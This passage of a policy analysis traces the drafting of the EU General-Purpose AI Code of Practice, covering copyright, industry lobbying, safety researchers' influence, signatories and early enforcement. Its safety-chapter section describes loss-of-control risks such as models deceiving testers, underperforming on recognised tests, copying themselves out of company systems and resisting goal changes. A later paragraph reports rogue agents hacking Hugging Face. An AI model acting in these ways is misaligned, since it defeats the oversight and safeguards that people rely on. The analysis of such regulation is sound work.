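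The chairs then dropped the check entirely, so the July text gave companies more on this provision than the March draft had. Rightsholders can still sue, but lawyers cited in Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* consider this a blind spot, because unlawful content can enter training data unnoticed when a company buys the data from someone else.

#### Lawful access and pirate sites

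In the second draft, the duty to make efforts to ensure lawful access covered all text and data mining for training. In the third, the chairs restricted it to material that a company's crawlers collect from the web. COMMUNIA's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025) called this limitation "rather curious". COMMUNIA campaigns for the public domain and wider access to culture, so it has little obvious reason to side with the publishers.

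The restriction matters because companies obtain some of their data without crawling. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Meta trained its Llama 3 model on LibGen, a database of 7.5 million pirated books. Open Future, a non-profit, warned that the third draft would not cover downloading such collections.

The new rule was narrower but firmer. The second draft had called for "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure lawful access, while the third prohibited companies from circumventing paywalls and similar barriers when crawling. Rightsholders therefore lost the vague duty that had covered everything other than crawling.

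The second draft's rule on pirate sites covered "widely known" ones, which left companies to decide which sites qualified. The third draft's rule covered only sites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area had recognised as pirate sites. Rättighetsalliansen, a Swedish rightsholders' group, objected in its statement *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* that court cases take so long that companies could meanwhile copy from pirate sites not yet recognised.

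In the final text, the chairs still relied on courts and authorities to identify the sites but removed the words "reasonable efforts". Companies must now exclude the recognised sites, as the lawyers cited by Digital Watch confirm. An official list is easy to follow, so this duty probably burdens providers little, but rightsholders had asked for the change.

#### What the two sides said

Rightsholders' organisations said in a joint statement, published by the academic publishers' association STM, that "no Code would be better" than the third draft. They objected in particular to the repeated use of "reasonable efforts" and said the drafters had largely ignored their comments. The European Commission said the copyright section contained the "core measures" of the second draft in a simpler and clearer form.

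The Commission's description is hard to accept for third-party data, but it fits the rule on what users do with a model. The third draft still required companies to prohibit infringing uses in their terms and conditions, except for open-source models. A separate measure required "reasonable efforts" to prevent a model from memorising and reproducing works, which the chairs had softened from "best efforts". Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the chairs had turned the ban on infringing uses into a duty to make reasonable efforts, but the draft contained both.

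The third draft also guaranteed rightsholders less information. It only encouraged companies to publish a summary of their copyright policy, which the second draft had required. Under the Code's procedure, rightsholders could now complain only that a company had broken its commitments under the copyright section, and no longer that it had trained a model on their work without permission. The European Writers' Council had wanted companies to disclose every title they used, but no later version of the Code required this.

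COMMUNIA's *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) called the result "a mixed bag". The final chapter kept most of the third draft's structure, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. COMMUNIA later wrote in *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that resistance from several stakeholders had delayed the Code past its May deadline.

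### Requests that went against the pattern

Some providers did not get what they wanted. Hugging Face's comments on the third draft, also titled *EU AI Act*, repeated its objection to the mandatory risks because the chairs had not changed the approach it had criticised in December. It wanted companies to concentrate on more immediate problems. Hugging Face was reportedly invited to the provider workshops, so an invitation did not guarantee that a provider's requests would be met. Its view on this subject was also closer to that of the civil society organisations than to that of Google and Microsoft, so the industry did not have a single position.

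The chairs also strengthened the rules on outside assessment in the third draft, despite resistance from the technology industry. CDT credited them for this and for requiring companies to have a process for deciding not to release a model if safeguards are insufficient. Rightsholders gained the ban on circumventing paywalls and, at the end, the firmer rule on pirate sites. Civil society organisations won a more prominent place for fundamental rights in the final text.

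Other changes helped people on both sides. COMMUNIA welcomed the third draft's improvements for developers of open-source models, who are also providers. Some matches are trivial. The third draft changed "loss of human oversight" back to "loss of control" because participants had found that label clearer.

### How much the matches prove

Nobody can calculate a fair score for Google, Microsoft or Meta from the published evidence. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes only parts of their papers, and a campaign group has good reason to quote the requests that succeeded. A fair score would also include the requests the chairs refused. The result would depend on which versions are compared. The companies did very well between the second and third drafts, but the rule on pirate sites was firmer in the final text than in either of those drafts.

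The case for influence is strongest on discrimination. Google and Microsoft asked for a change to a category in the second draft, and the next draft contained that change. Civil society organisations had asked for the opposite, so the chairs were not following a general wish among participants. The law had not changed between the drafts, and the chairs' reference to other laws does not explain why they kept manipulation on the list. However, the chairs received 336 submissions on the second draft, and other participants may have made the same request. There is also no sign that the chairs copied the companies' wording.

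The companies' general argument that the Code went beyond the AI Act may have had a wider effect than any single request. In March the chairs gave similar reasons for several cuts. They dropped a measure on recording how many people use a model because the Act did not require it. They also limited the duty to publish safety documents to cases where publication was necessary to assess and reduce risks, in order "to better align with the AI Act". The companies may have persuaded the chairs, or the AI Office's lawyers may have given the same advice.

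The companies objected to the check on third-party data, and the chairs first narrowed it and then removed it. Rightsholders, who had lobbyists and lawyers of their own, opposed this. The chairs gave no public reason comparable to the one they gave on discrimination, so it is less clear why the companies succeeded. Their threat not to sign the code is a plausible explanation, because rightsholders could not make the same threat.

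Preference attainment therefore supports a limited version of the claim that industry shaped the text. The largest companies got several important changes they had asked for, and their pressure probably contributed to at least two of them, on discrimination and third-party data. But the chairs refused some providers' requests and reversed part of the third draft's weakening before July, so the evidence does not show that the companies dictated the Code.

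## Were AI safety researchers heard?

AI safety researchers had more influence on the Code than on any earlier stage of the EU's AI rules, mainly because several of them wrote part of it. "AI safety researchers" here means researchers and organisations concerned with severe risks from highly capable models, including loss of human control over them. The European Commission listed "AI safety experts" as contributors to the Code separately from academics and civil society organisations, though many belong to one of those groups too. CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase* (2025) calls safety organisations "effective altruists or long-termists". Effective altruism is a philosophical movement, and long-termists give great weight to the distant future, but not everyone who worries about dangerous AI accepts either label.

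### Requests before the Code, 2020 to 2023

AI safety researchers started from a weak position. In 2019 the expert group had cut its section on long-term risks to a footnote, and the White Paper dealt with uses of AI such as recruitment. Research centres at Cambridge and Oxford that study catastrophic risks answered the 2020 consultation and broadly supported binding rules, but the questionnaire had no questions about highly capable models.

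Their requests became more specific after the Commission published its proposal. In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute told the Commission that the proposal overlooked general-purpose systems and that the law should cover them. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter, which Yoshua Bengio signed, asking AI companies to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That July, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI was the lead author of a paper proposing that developers of the most capable models assess risks before release and let outside experts examine the models. In September The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, proposed tiers of duties for general-purpose models, with the strictest for the most capable.

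The Act's rules match several of these requests, but it is hard to credit the safety organisations with any one of them. Three months before general-purpose systems first appeared in a Council text, the Future of Life Institute asked for the Act to cover them, but that text would have largely exempted them. Governments changed course in 2022, and ChatGPT probably did more than any submission to convince Parliament. The separate tier for the most capable models matches The Future Society's proposal, but Microsoft also asked for rules limited to such models in October 2023. Both would count as successful on a preference-attainment score, which compares requests with outcomes.

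Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires model evaluations, risk assessment and incident reports, resembles the list of safety standards proposed in Markus Anderljung's 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation". Some of his co-authors worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so these ideas already had support inside the industry. Lawmakers did not adopt a pause on AI development.

### From commenting to drafting

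The Commission's biographies of the chairs and vice-chairs, reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024), show that several had worked on the safety of advanced AI. Working group 3, on technical measures, had the closest ties to the field. Bengio chaired it while leading an international scientific report on AI safety. One of his vice-chairs, Daniel Privitera, was that report's lead writer and ran a non-profit in Berlin. The other, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute as a government adviser and had earlier done research at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal.

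In working group 2, Matthias Samwald studied AI in science and medicine and how to keep such systems safe and reliable. Alexander Zacherl had worked at DeepMind and then helped build the UK institute's research team. Marta Ziosi researched standards for the most advanced models, but her doctorate was on algorithmic bias. In working group 4, Anderljung had the longest record in the field. Anka Reuel worked on technical AI governance, and Marietje Schaake was a former member of the European Parliament.

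*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists these nine people as authors on its title page. They could decide the text's structure and what a company had to do unless it qualified for an exception. Other participants had to persuade them to make changes. But the nine authors also needed a text that the AI Office would accept and companies would sign.

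Bengio and Anderljung's role makes preference attainment a poor measure of the safety organisations' influence. If a safety organisation asked for something that either of them already favoured, a match between the request and the final text does not show that the submission made any difference.

### What the Safety and Security chapter requires

The chapter applies only to companies whose models carry systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's web edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, also provides the full text, with a statement by the nine authors. The institute runs that website and a newsletter on the AI Act, so a party to this debate supplies much of the public information about it. For example, Farrell and Emborg, who work for the think tank Pour Demain and the institute, wrote the site's introduction to the Code.

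A company that plans to release a new model has to take these steps:

1. It writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will manage systemic risks, and completes it at least two weeks before release.
2. It identifies the risks, including the four mandatory ones, and describes scenarios in which each could cause harm.
3. It tests the model, gathers other evidence, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
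4. It compares the results with risk levels that it has defined in advance. For the four mandatory risks, these levels must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities and include at least one that the model has not reached. The company also has to add a safety margin.
5. If a risk is unacceptable, it must not proceed until it has added safeguards and assessed the model again. It may have to restrict or withdraw a model that is already on sale.
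6. It sends the AI Office a Model Report, which explains why the risks are acceptable and what would make that conclusion invalid.

After release, the company has to monitor the model and report serious incidents. The first report is due within two days if the model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and within ten days for a death.

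The main weakness is in the fourth step, because each company decides which risks are acceptable. The AI Office sees the reasoning and can challenge it, but the Code sets no common limit. Two companies could therefore test equally dangerous models and reach different decisions.

#### Loss of control

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* described loss of control in one line, as the inability to control powerful autonomous models. The final text defines it as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include a model having goals that people didn't intend, deceiving people, replicating itself or resisting changes to its goals.

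Loss of control is hard to test for because a model that can deceive people might also deceive its testers, for example by recognising a test and performing worse than it can. The chapter requires companies to use testing methods that reduce this risk. They must also give their testers suitable access to the model, which may include its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards.

The security rules treat the model itself as a possible insider threat. Companies must isolate models so that the models cannot easily copy themselves out of company systems, and if one does, the incident counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. A company should also tell the AI Office about developments that make safeguards harder to assess, such as a model's reasoning becoming harder for people to follow.

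Critics, including Hugging Face, had called the focus on such risks speculative. According to Uuk, by November 2026 the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and reports that new models were harder to monitor.

The final text gives less prominence to one of the safety field's concerns, the use of models to automate AI research. The first draft listed this as a separate systemic risk because it could speed up development unpredictably. In the final text it appears only as a possible source of risk and as part of the definition of loss of control.

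### External assessment, from first draft to final text

Companies have an interest in finding their own models safe, and they may lack expertise on subjects such as biological weapons. Safety organisations therefore wanted independent experts to test models before release. The AI Act allowed this but did not require it. Recital 114 mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate", so both sides could claim that their position followed the law.

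| Text | Rule before release | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | "Sufficient independent expert testing" of models with systemic risk | None specified; the chairs asked when testing would be unnecessary |
| Second draft | External assessment of certain risks only | Not needed if the company shows that the model adds no risk and has enough expertise itself; internal assessment if it finds no assessor |
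| Third draft | External risk assessment, including model evaluations | Models that "can be deemed sufficiently safe" |
| Final Code | External model evaluations for each systemic risk | Models as safe as a known reference model; no qualified evaluator found |

#### The decision tree

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* summarises the conflicting requests about assessment that the chairs received after the first draft. Some participants wanted stricter requirements, and others wanted the whole commitment to be voluntary. Providers argued that there were too few qualified assessors, that the work could be unnecessary and onerous, and that compulsory assessment might become a system of pre-release approval.

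The chairs answered with a decision tree. For each systemic risk, a company did not need an outside assessor if it could show that its model added no risk beyond that of comparable models already on the EU market, and if it had the expertise to assess the risk itself. If it needed an assessor but could not find one after a serious search, it could rely on its own staff and explain why. It could also disagree with the assessor's conclusions if it recorded the disagreement.

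The draft now required outside assessment only in residual cases, which CSIS considered probably its most notable concession to industry. Safety organisations still wanted outside assessment to be mandatory. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed with them, so the providers were not united.

After the concession, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, still objected to "mandatory third-party risk assessments". It argued that they contradicted the Act's risk-based approach, could expose trade secrets and would create bottlenecks. The concern about bottlenecks was reasonable because few organisations could test the most advanced models, but compulsory testing would also give more organisations a reason to learn how.

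#### The return to a general rule

In the third draft, reproduced by Digital Watch, the chairs again required outside assessment for all models except those that met certain conditions. Some people then discussed removing the requirement altogether, according to Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, but it stayed in the final text.

The final exemption for safe models is narrower than the second draft's. If a company's new model were much better than its last one at programming and general reasoning, but no better at biology, the second draft would have let the company avoid an outside assessment of biological risks by showing that the model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market. A company catching up with a rival could have made the same argument about all of its model's risks.

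Under the final text, the company must compare the new model with a specific reference model that it knows in detail, usually one of its own. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general capability and on tests related to the risk, apart from minor increases that do not make it more dangerous. The model in the example would score too high on general capability, so outside evaluators would have to examine it for biological risks too. In practice, the rule covers almost any clearly more capable model.

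The Code still has two gaps. A model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full risk assessment, unless there is reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This gap matters less as newer models surpass older ones. A company can also proceed without outside evaluators if it cannot find qualified ones, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then treat the missing evaluation as an additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

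The chairs also narrowed the outsiders' role. The third draft called for external "systemic risk assessments", while the final text requires external "model evaluations". Evaluators test what a model can do, but the company alone decides whether the model's overall risk is acceptable. The industry position paper had requested something close to this, saying that "independent testing should be preferred" to third-party risk assessments. The paper does not explain the phrase, and other participants may have suggested the same compromise.

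The evaluators cannot block a release, so providers avoided the approval system they had feared. A provider only has to tell the AI Office whether and how the evaluators' findings affected its decision.

#### Testing after release

Safety researchers did better on access to models after release. The first draft only said that companies could, for example, give independent researchers access and promise not to retaliate against them. The final text requires companies to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. The evaluators must be able to study the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning.

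Companies also promise not to take legal or technical action against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential user data. Companies can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days.

In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, Partnership on AI welcomed the external evaluations and said most of its recommendations were in the final text. The organisation brings together companies, academics and non-profits, so its approval suggests the compromise had support beyond the safety field. Partnership on AI still wanted more detailed rules and stronger legal protection for evaluators.

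### What the safety side gave up

The AI Office lost the chance to see a company's safety report well before release. The first draft required companies to send reports before making the decisions those reports covered. Under the final text, the report is due by the time the model goes on the market, and a company acting in good faith can send the full version up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim report. The Office may not see the full report until people are already using the model.

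Whistleblower protection also weakened. In the third draft, companies promised not to retaliate against workers who informed the AI Office about systemic risks. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, write that the final text only refers to the EU's whistleblower directive, which probably would not protect employees in the United States. That is slightly too harsh, since the text also mentions non-retaliation as one example of a healthy risk culture. But this is much weaker than the earlier promise, and many of the people who could warn the AI Office work in California. The chapter's drafters acknowledged the gap in their statement and asked the Office to create its own reporting channel.

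The third draft set a minimum security level, taken from a RAND report on protecting models from theft, and required companies to work towards higher ones. The final text lets each company set its own security goal, but the goal must cover attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. That minimum is still fairly concrete, but the text no longer explicitly pushes companies to protect against stronger attackers, such as foreign states.

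Safety organisations have since turned to enforcement. In November 2026 The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French organisation CeSIA sent EU leaders an open letter, which Uuk summarises. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to check them. They also wanted the Commission to be ready to impose fines and remove models from the market. Their complaint fits the chapter, which gives the AI Office a great deal of information but relies on the company to produce most of it.

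### Three objections to the safety researchers' role

#### Catastrophic risks and fundamental rights

Rights groups objected that rare catastrophes had displaced more immediate harms, such as discrimination and damage to democracy. The final list of mandatory risks supports their objection. It includes weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, all central concerns of the safety field, while discrimination lost its mandatory place in March 2025. Democracy fared somewhat better because harmful manipulation remained on the list. But the first draft had named election interference and loss of trust in the media, while the final definition refers only to democratic processes in general.

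But the same chairs had included discrimination in their first two drafts, and there is no sign that safety organisations joined Google and Microsoft in asking for the change.

The experts who wrote the chapter nevertheless agreed with the reasoning behind the change. In their statement of July 2025, they asked the Commission to clarify that the duties apply only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They had intended the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and feared that hundreds of models would soon exceed the Act's computing threshold. Soder and Prović put the number of models already above it at about 33, although one provider may have several of them.

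A narrow scope keeps the AI Office focused on the most dangerous models and spares smaller companies. But it also makes discrimination easier to leave out, which weaker models can cause too. Here the safety researchers' priorities matched the companies' interests, and rights groups had reason to feel outnumbered.

#### Were the drafters activists?

Most of the working groups' chairs held posts at universities or research institutes, and several had worked in industry. The industry paper in the German register described the groups as "led by members of civil society", which is misleading if it means that campaign groups ran them. Privitera, who headed a policy non-profit, fits the paper's description best.

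The complaint is stronger if it is about the AI Office's conflict-of-interest rules, which did not exclude people with firm opinions. Bengio had publicly supported a pause in AI development, and Anderljung had already proposed external scrutiny. Participants who opposed compulsory testing therefore had to argue their case to people who had endorsed something similar.

Almost any expert on dangerous capabilities would have had views on how to regulate them. Excluding people with financial interests ruled out most employees of the leading companies, which made academics and non-profit researchers the obvious choice. The drafts give little evidence that the chairs ignored industry. The chairs limited external assessment in December, restored it in a different form in March and dropped several other safeguards before July.

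The chairs acted as advocates after they finished their work. In their statement, they called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, a team to follow technical developments, and faster hiring at higher pay. But they also asked the Commission to keep the number of regulated companies small, which suggests they did not want as much regulation as possible.

#### Experts from outside the EU

Digital Watch reports that three members of the European Parliament had doubts about the chairs' international expertise, but it is unclear from the report whether they wanted more of it or less. Others doubted whether people from outside the EU should write guidance on an EU law.

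According to the biographies in IEU Monitoring, ten of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs were EU citizens, as were seven of the nine people who wrote the Safety and Security chapter, which answers part of this objection. Bengio and Rajkumar are Canadian, and Rishi Bommasani, who worked on transparency, is American. But most of the 13 worked outside the EU, so critics could reasonably say the Commission had relied on foreign institutions.

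British experience was especially important for the safety chapter. Zacherl and Rajkumar had helped set up the UK's AI Safety Institute, and Anderljung had worked in the Cabinet Office. Britain created the institute in 2023, before the AI Office existed, so the institute was an obvious place to find people who had tested advanced models for a government. The people who wrote the chapter also cited the institute's recruitment methods as an example for the Commission.

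### The Scientific Panel

Safety researchers now have a formal role in enforcing the rules. The AI Act created a Scientific Panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office on general-purpose models. The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice's safety chapter must consider relevant information from the panel when they identify risks.

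The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, worked on AI at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Its vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, led The Future Society while the chairs were drafting the Code. Both organisations had tried to influence the AI Act from outside. Companies could object to both appointments on the same grounds as they did to the Code's drafters, but the panel only advises, and the Commission decides whether to act against a provider.

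Digital rights groups have a place on the Advisory Forum. According to Uuk, the Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe as one of its two co-chairs in November 2026. She represents non-commercial views, and the other co-chair, who comes from a Portuguese AI analytics company, represents commercial ones. At the same meeting, the leaders of the Scientific Panel discussed with the Forum how the two bodies could work together.

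## Did the Code process hold together?

The chairs finished the Code ten weeks late, only one organisation is known to have walked out of the process, and most of the leading Western developers signed. It is too early for a firm verdict on whether a regulator can apply the text, because the AI Office could not enforce the duties behind it until August 2026.

### Ten weeks late

The schedule began to slip in February 2025, when the third draft was due. On 21 February the Commission postponed it on its website to the end of the month or early March, according to Agence Europe's *Publication of third version of European AI Code of Practice postponed* (2025). It came out on 11 March, 52 days before the legal deadline of 2 May. In that time the chairs had to collect and read another round of comments, hold more workshops and write a final text that the leading companies would accept.

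The chairs did not finish the Code on time. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'* gave early summer as the new date and described criticism from many sides and intense lobbying by the large technology companies. The timetable was already tight because the AI Office announced the chairs two months after the Act entered into force, leaving them seven months for a job that lawmakers had thought would take nine.

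Missing the deadline carried no penalty. The Act allowed the Commission to impose its own common rules only if there was no adequate code by 2 August, and the chairs delivered theirs three weeks before that. The delay mostly hurt the companies, because it used up three-quarters of the three months lawmakers had left between the Code and the start of the duties it explains. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), dated 17 July, the European Commission promised to publish a list of signatories on 1 August. A company that wanted to be on the first list had two weeks to get a signature from someone with the authority to bind it.

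Providers had asked for a grace period. Kroet, in *EU waiting for companies to sign delayed AI Code*, cites an unnamed source who said that signatories would not have to comply fully on 2 August. Given that assurance and a year without fines, the weeks of delay probably did little lasting harm.

The procedure for drafting the Code was fast, though its critics have a point about legitimacy. The European standards bodies, which work by consensus, were so late with the standards for high-risk AI that lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties by a year or more. The Code's chairs did not need consensus, and their text was ready before the duties for general-purpose AI applied.

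### A walk-out and a letter from Washington

The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the drafting of the Code on 2 April 2025. Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations* reports that the group left because the draft did not protect people's right to information and because the technology industry had an "overwhelming influence" on the work. The group was particularly worried about deepfakes and mass disinformation.

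The drafts give some support to the first complaint. The first draft named loss of trust in the media among the systemic risks, and later versions did not give it the same prominence. The organisation gave up little formal influence by leaving, because written comments on the third draft had closed three days earlier and the plenary never saw another draft. It gained some attention, as Eunews reported the departure together with the letter that members of Parliament had sent about the third draft.

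Other civil society organisations stayed because they feared the Code would become even weaker without them. A walk-out could embarrass the AI Office but not block the text, because the chairs didn't need anyone's agreement. Some participants may have left without announcing it. Written comments fell between the second and third drafts, which unannounced departures would explain as well as fatigue would. The 13 chairs and vice-chairs, whose loss would have hurt the process most, all stayed until July, although they were unpaid and had expected to finish by April.

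The US government was not a member of the plenary and used diplomatic channels. Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several national governments to oppose the draft Code. Writing to the governments made sense because their representatives on the AI Board would later help decide whether the Code was adequate.

This letter had no obvious effect on the text. The largest concessions to industry, including the one on discrimination, were already in the draft of 11 March. Between then and July the chairs dropped the check on third-party data and the promise to protect whistleblowers, which presumably suited the US government, but they also tightened the rule on pirate sites and kept external evaluation. American companies were asking for similar changes anyway, so nobody can tell from the drafts which changes, if any, came from diplomatic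 pressure. When the Commission accepted the Code despite the letter, the US administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, but Meta chose not to sign.

### Who signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) gives the number of first signatories on 1 August 2025. The list has changed since. In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 companies that had signed the whole Code. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21:

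- **Large American companies:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and ServiceNow.
- **Other developers:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias and WRITER.

Eight signatories on the earlier list are missing from the later one, which has one new name, AI Studio Delta. All eight were little-known firms, such as Lawise, Accexible and Virtuo Turing, and no major developer has left. The page has no explanation for the removals. Only providers of general-purpose models may sign, so some of the eight may not have qualified, or they may have withdrawn.

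The number of signatories means little by itself. The European Commission sets no deadline for signing, and companies whose models carry no systemic risk can leave out the safety chapter. A small developer that signs the Code mostly has to fill in a documentation form and adopt a copyright policy. Comparing what companies said before the Code came out with what they then did is more informative.

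| Company | Position before publication | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Cast doubt on its participation; wanted weaker rules on discrimination and copyright | Signed |
| Microsoft | Asked governments to support the same changes | Signed |
| Anthropic | Its head supported mandatory outside assessment | Signed |
| Mistral AI | Joined a call for a two-year pause, days before publication | Signed |
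| Meta | Said it would not sign without significant changes | Refused |
| Hugging Face | Objected to the choice of mandatory risks | Not on the list |
| Apple | Reportedly invited to the provider workshops | Not on the list |

The heads of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens, Philips and the chip equipment maker ASML, called for a pause. Kroet reports that they wanted a "two-year clock-stop" on the duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Mistral had nevertheless signed the Code by 1 August.

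Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) quotes the reasons two of the American companies gave. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, said the company would sign but that the rules risked "slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI". His counterpart at Meta, Joel Kaplan, said the Code's over-reach would "throttle" the most advanced models in Europe.

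Google and Meta had both criticised the second draft, and both got changes they wanted in the third. These concessions were not enough to win Meta's signature, though they may have been necessary for Google's. Nobody outside the companies knows whether Google would have refused a stricter text. It had reasons to sign even a text it disliked, because a provider that refuses, as Meta did, must explain to the Commission how else it complies and can expect closer scrutiny.

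Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions over-reach. This fits the view of the non-profit representative who thought resistance on copyright was stronger than resistance to mandatory outside testing. One might have expected the reverse, because providers fought hard against such testing during the drafting.

The large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, are also absent from the list. But the safety chapter was intended for only about 5 to 15 companies, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, whose signatures mattered most for its purpose, have all signed it.

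### The Commission's assessment

The Commission published its opinion on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began. CADE, a project that follows digital policy for civil society, summarises the opinion in *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The Commission found that the Code, which has three chapters and twelve commitments, "adequately covers" the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and praised its clear objectives and practical tools, such as the documentation form.

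The opinion also addressed the Code's lack of key performance indicators. Article 56 calls for such indicators only "as appropriate", so their absence did not make the Code unlawful. The Commission considered the reporting commitments adequate for the time being, especially those on systemic risk. That is consistent with what the chairs had said in March, when they removed indicators that companies could satisfy without becoming any safer. But the reports mostly go to the AI Office, whereas published indicators would have let outsiders compare companies.

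According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the AI Board assessed the Code separately. This second check was useful because the Commission had organised the drafting and advised the drafters of the text it was judging. But the Board had little room to reject the Code, because a negative opinion would have left providers without one on the day their duties began, and the Commission would have had to write common rules from scratch.

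### What others made of it

An article from Chatham House, a London think tank, gave one of the more favourable outside assessments. It called the process "transparent" and "inclusive", and suggested the Code could guide regulators elsewhere. It also reported that some civil society organisations saw privileged access for American companies, while others liked the openness but struggled with the speed and technical detail. The description "transparent" is generous, since participants said they never received the promised minutes.

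Chatham House's recommendation is better than its verdict. It wanted the AI Office and the chairs to publish a report on how they had designed the process, covering how to keep an open consultation from becoming overcrowded, which meetings to close, and how to handle lobbying by very powerful companies. The chairs signed a confidentiality declaration, so they cannot write such a report on their own initiative.

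MEPs Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, who lead Parliament's working group on the AI Act, also approved of the Code, calling it timely and practical, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*. They acknowledged that lobbying and geopolitics had put the drafters under considerable pressure, but thought the result balanced the concerns of industry and civil society. Benifei's approval carries some weight because he had signed the July 2024 letter against leaving the drafting to providers. But as a lead negotiator of the Act, he also had a strong interest in seeing its rules start on time.

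Rightsholders were much less happy. When the Code came out, Kroet reported that publishers and other rightsholders were concerned that it conflicted with EU copyright law. The European Alliance of News Agencies had made more specific objections to the March draft: providers no longer had to publish their copyright policies, the measures against pirate sites were too weak, and the draft relied on robots.txt. News agencies sell their stories to newspapers and broadcasters, so the stories appear on websites whose robots.txt files the agencies do not control. In the final text, the chairs strengthened the rule on pirate sites but left the other two problems largely as they were.

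In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, welcomed the final text as a significant step towards transparency and accountability but objected to the "closed-doors process conducted with industry". It also wanted the AI Office to update the three chapters separately, which would help small organisations by letting them follow only the chapter that concerned them.

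### The first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), a note by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists the Office's main powers. The Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, and require a provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission gave providers until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

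*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026), published two days before the powers took effect, reports the company's own account of how it follows the Code. Such accounts show that a signatory takes the Code seriously enough to explain its practices, but they cannot show that it complies.

The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, says they were less simple than the title suggests. Companies whose models carry systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and opened channels for complaints, downstream providers and whistleblowers. The safety chapter's drafters had asked for a whistleblower channel in July 2025, after the promise of non-retaliation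 was dropped from their text, so the new channel partly makes up for that loss.

The Office soon had more to ask about. Uuk reports that after rogue OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, warned of more such incidents. In 2024, Hugging Face had complained that the Code concentrated on remote and speculative risks and neglected everyday harms. It may still be right about everyday harms, but loss of control no longer looks remote.

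In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety and security practices. Signatories have promised to report serious incidents to the AI Office within days, so in principle the Commission should already have known the number. Perhaps the companies judged that some incidents fell short of the Code's definition of "serious", or perhaps the reports lacked details the Commission wanted. Either would be a weakness worth fixing when the AI Office next reviews the Code.

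The text also leaves some signatories unsure what to do. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted in 2025 that the final version gave less detail than earlier drafts on how companies should set up their risk frameworks and relied more on general principles. It suggested that the Commission might hope companies will develop a common practice among themselves.

The Commission has since had to fill one of these gaps. The first measure of Commitment 8 in the safety chapter requires providers to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on this measure because "the need for clarification is greatest here". It interprets the wording as a court would, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries,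 and turns the result into a checklist.

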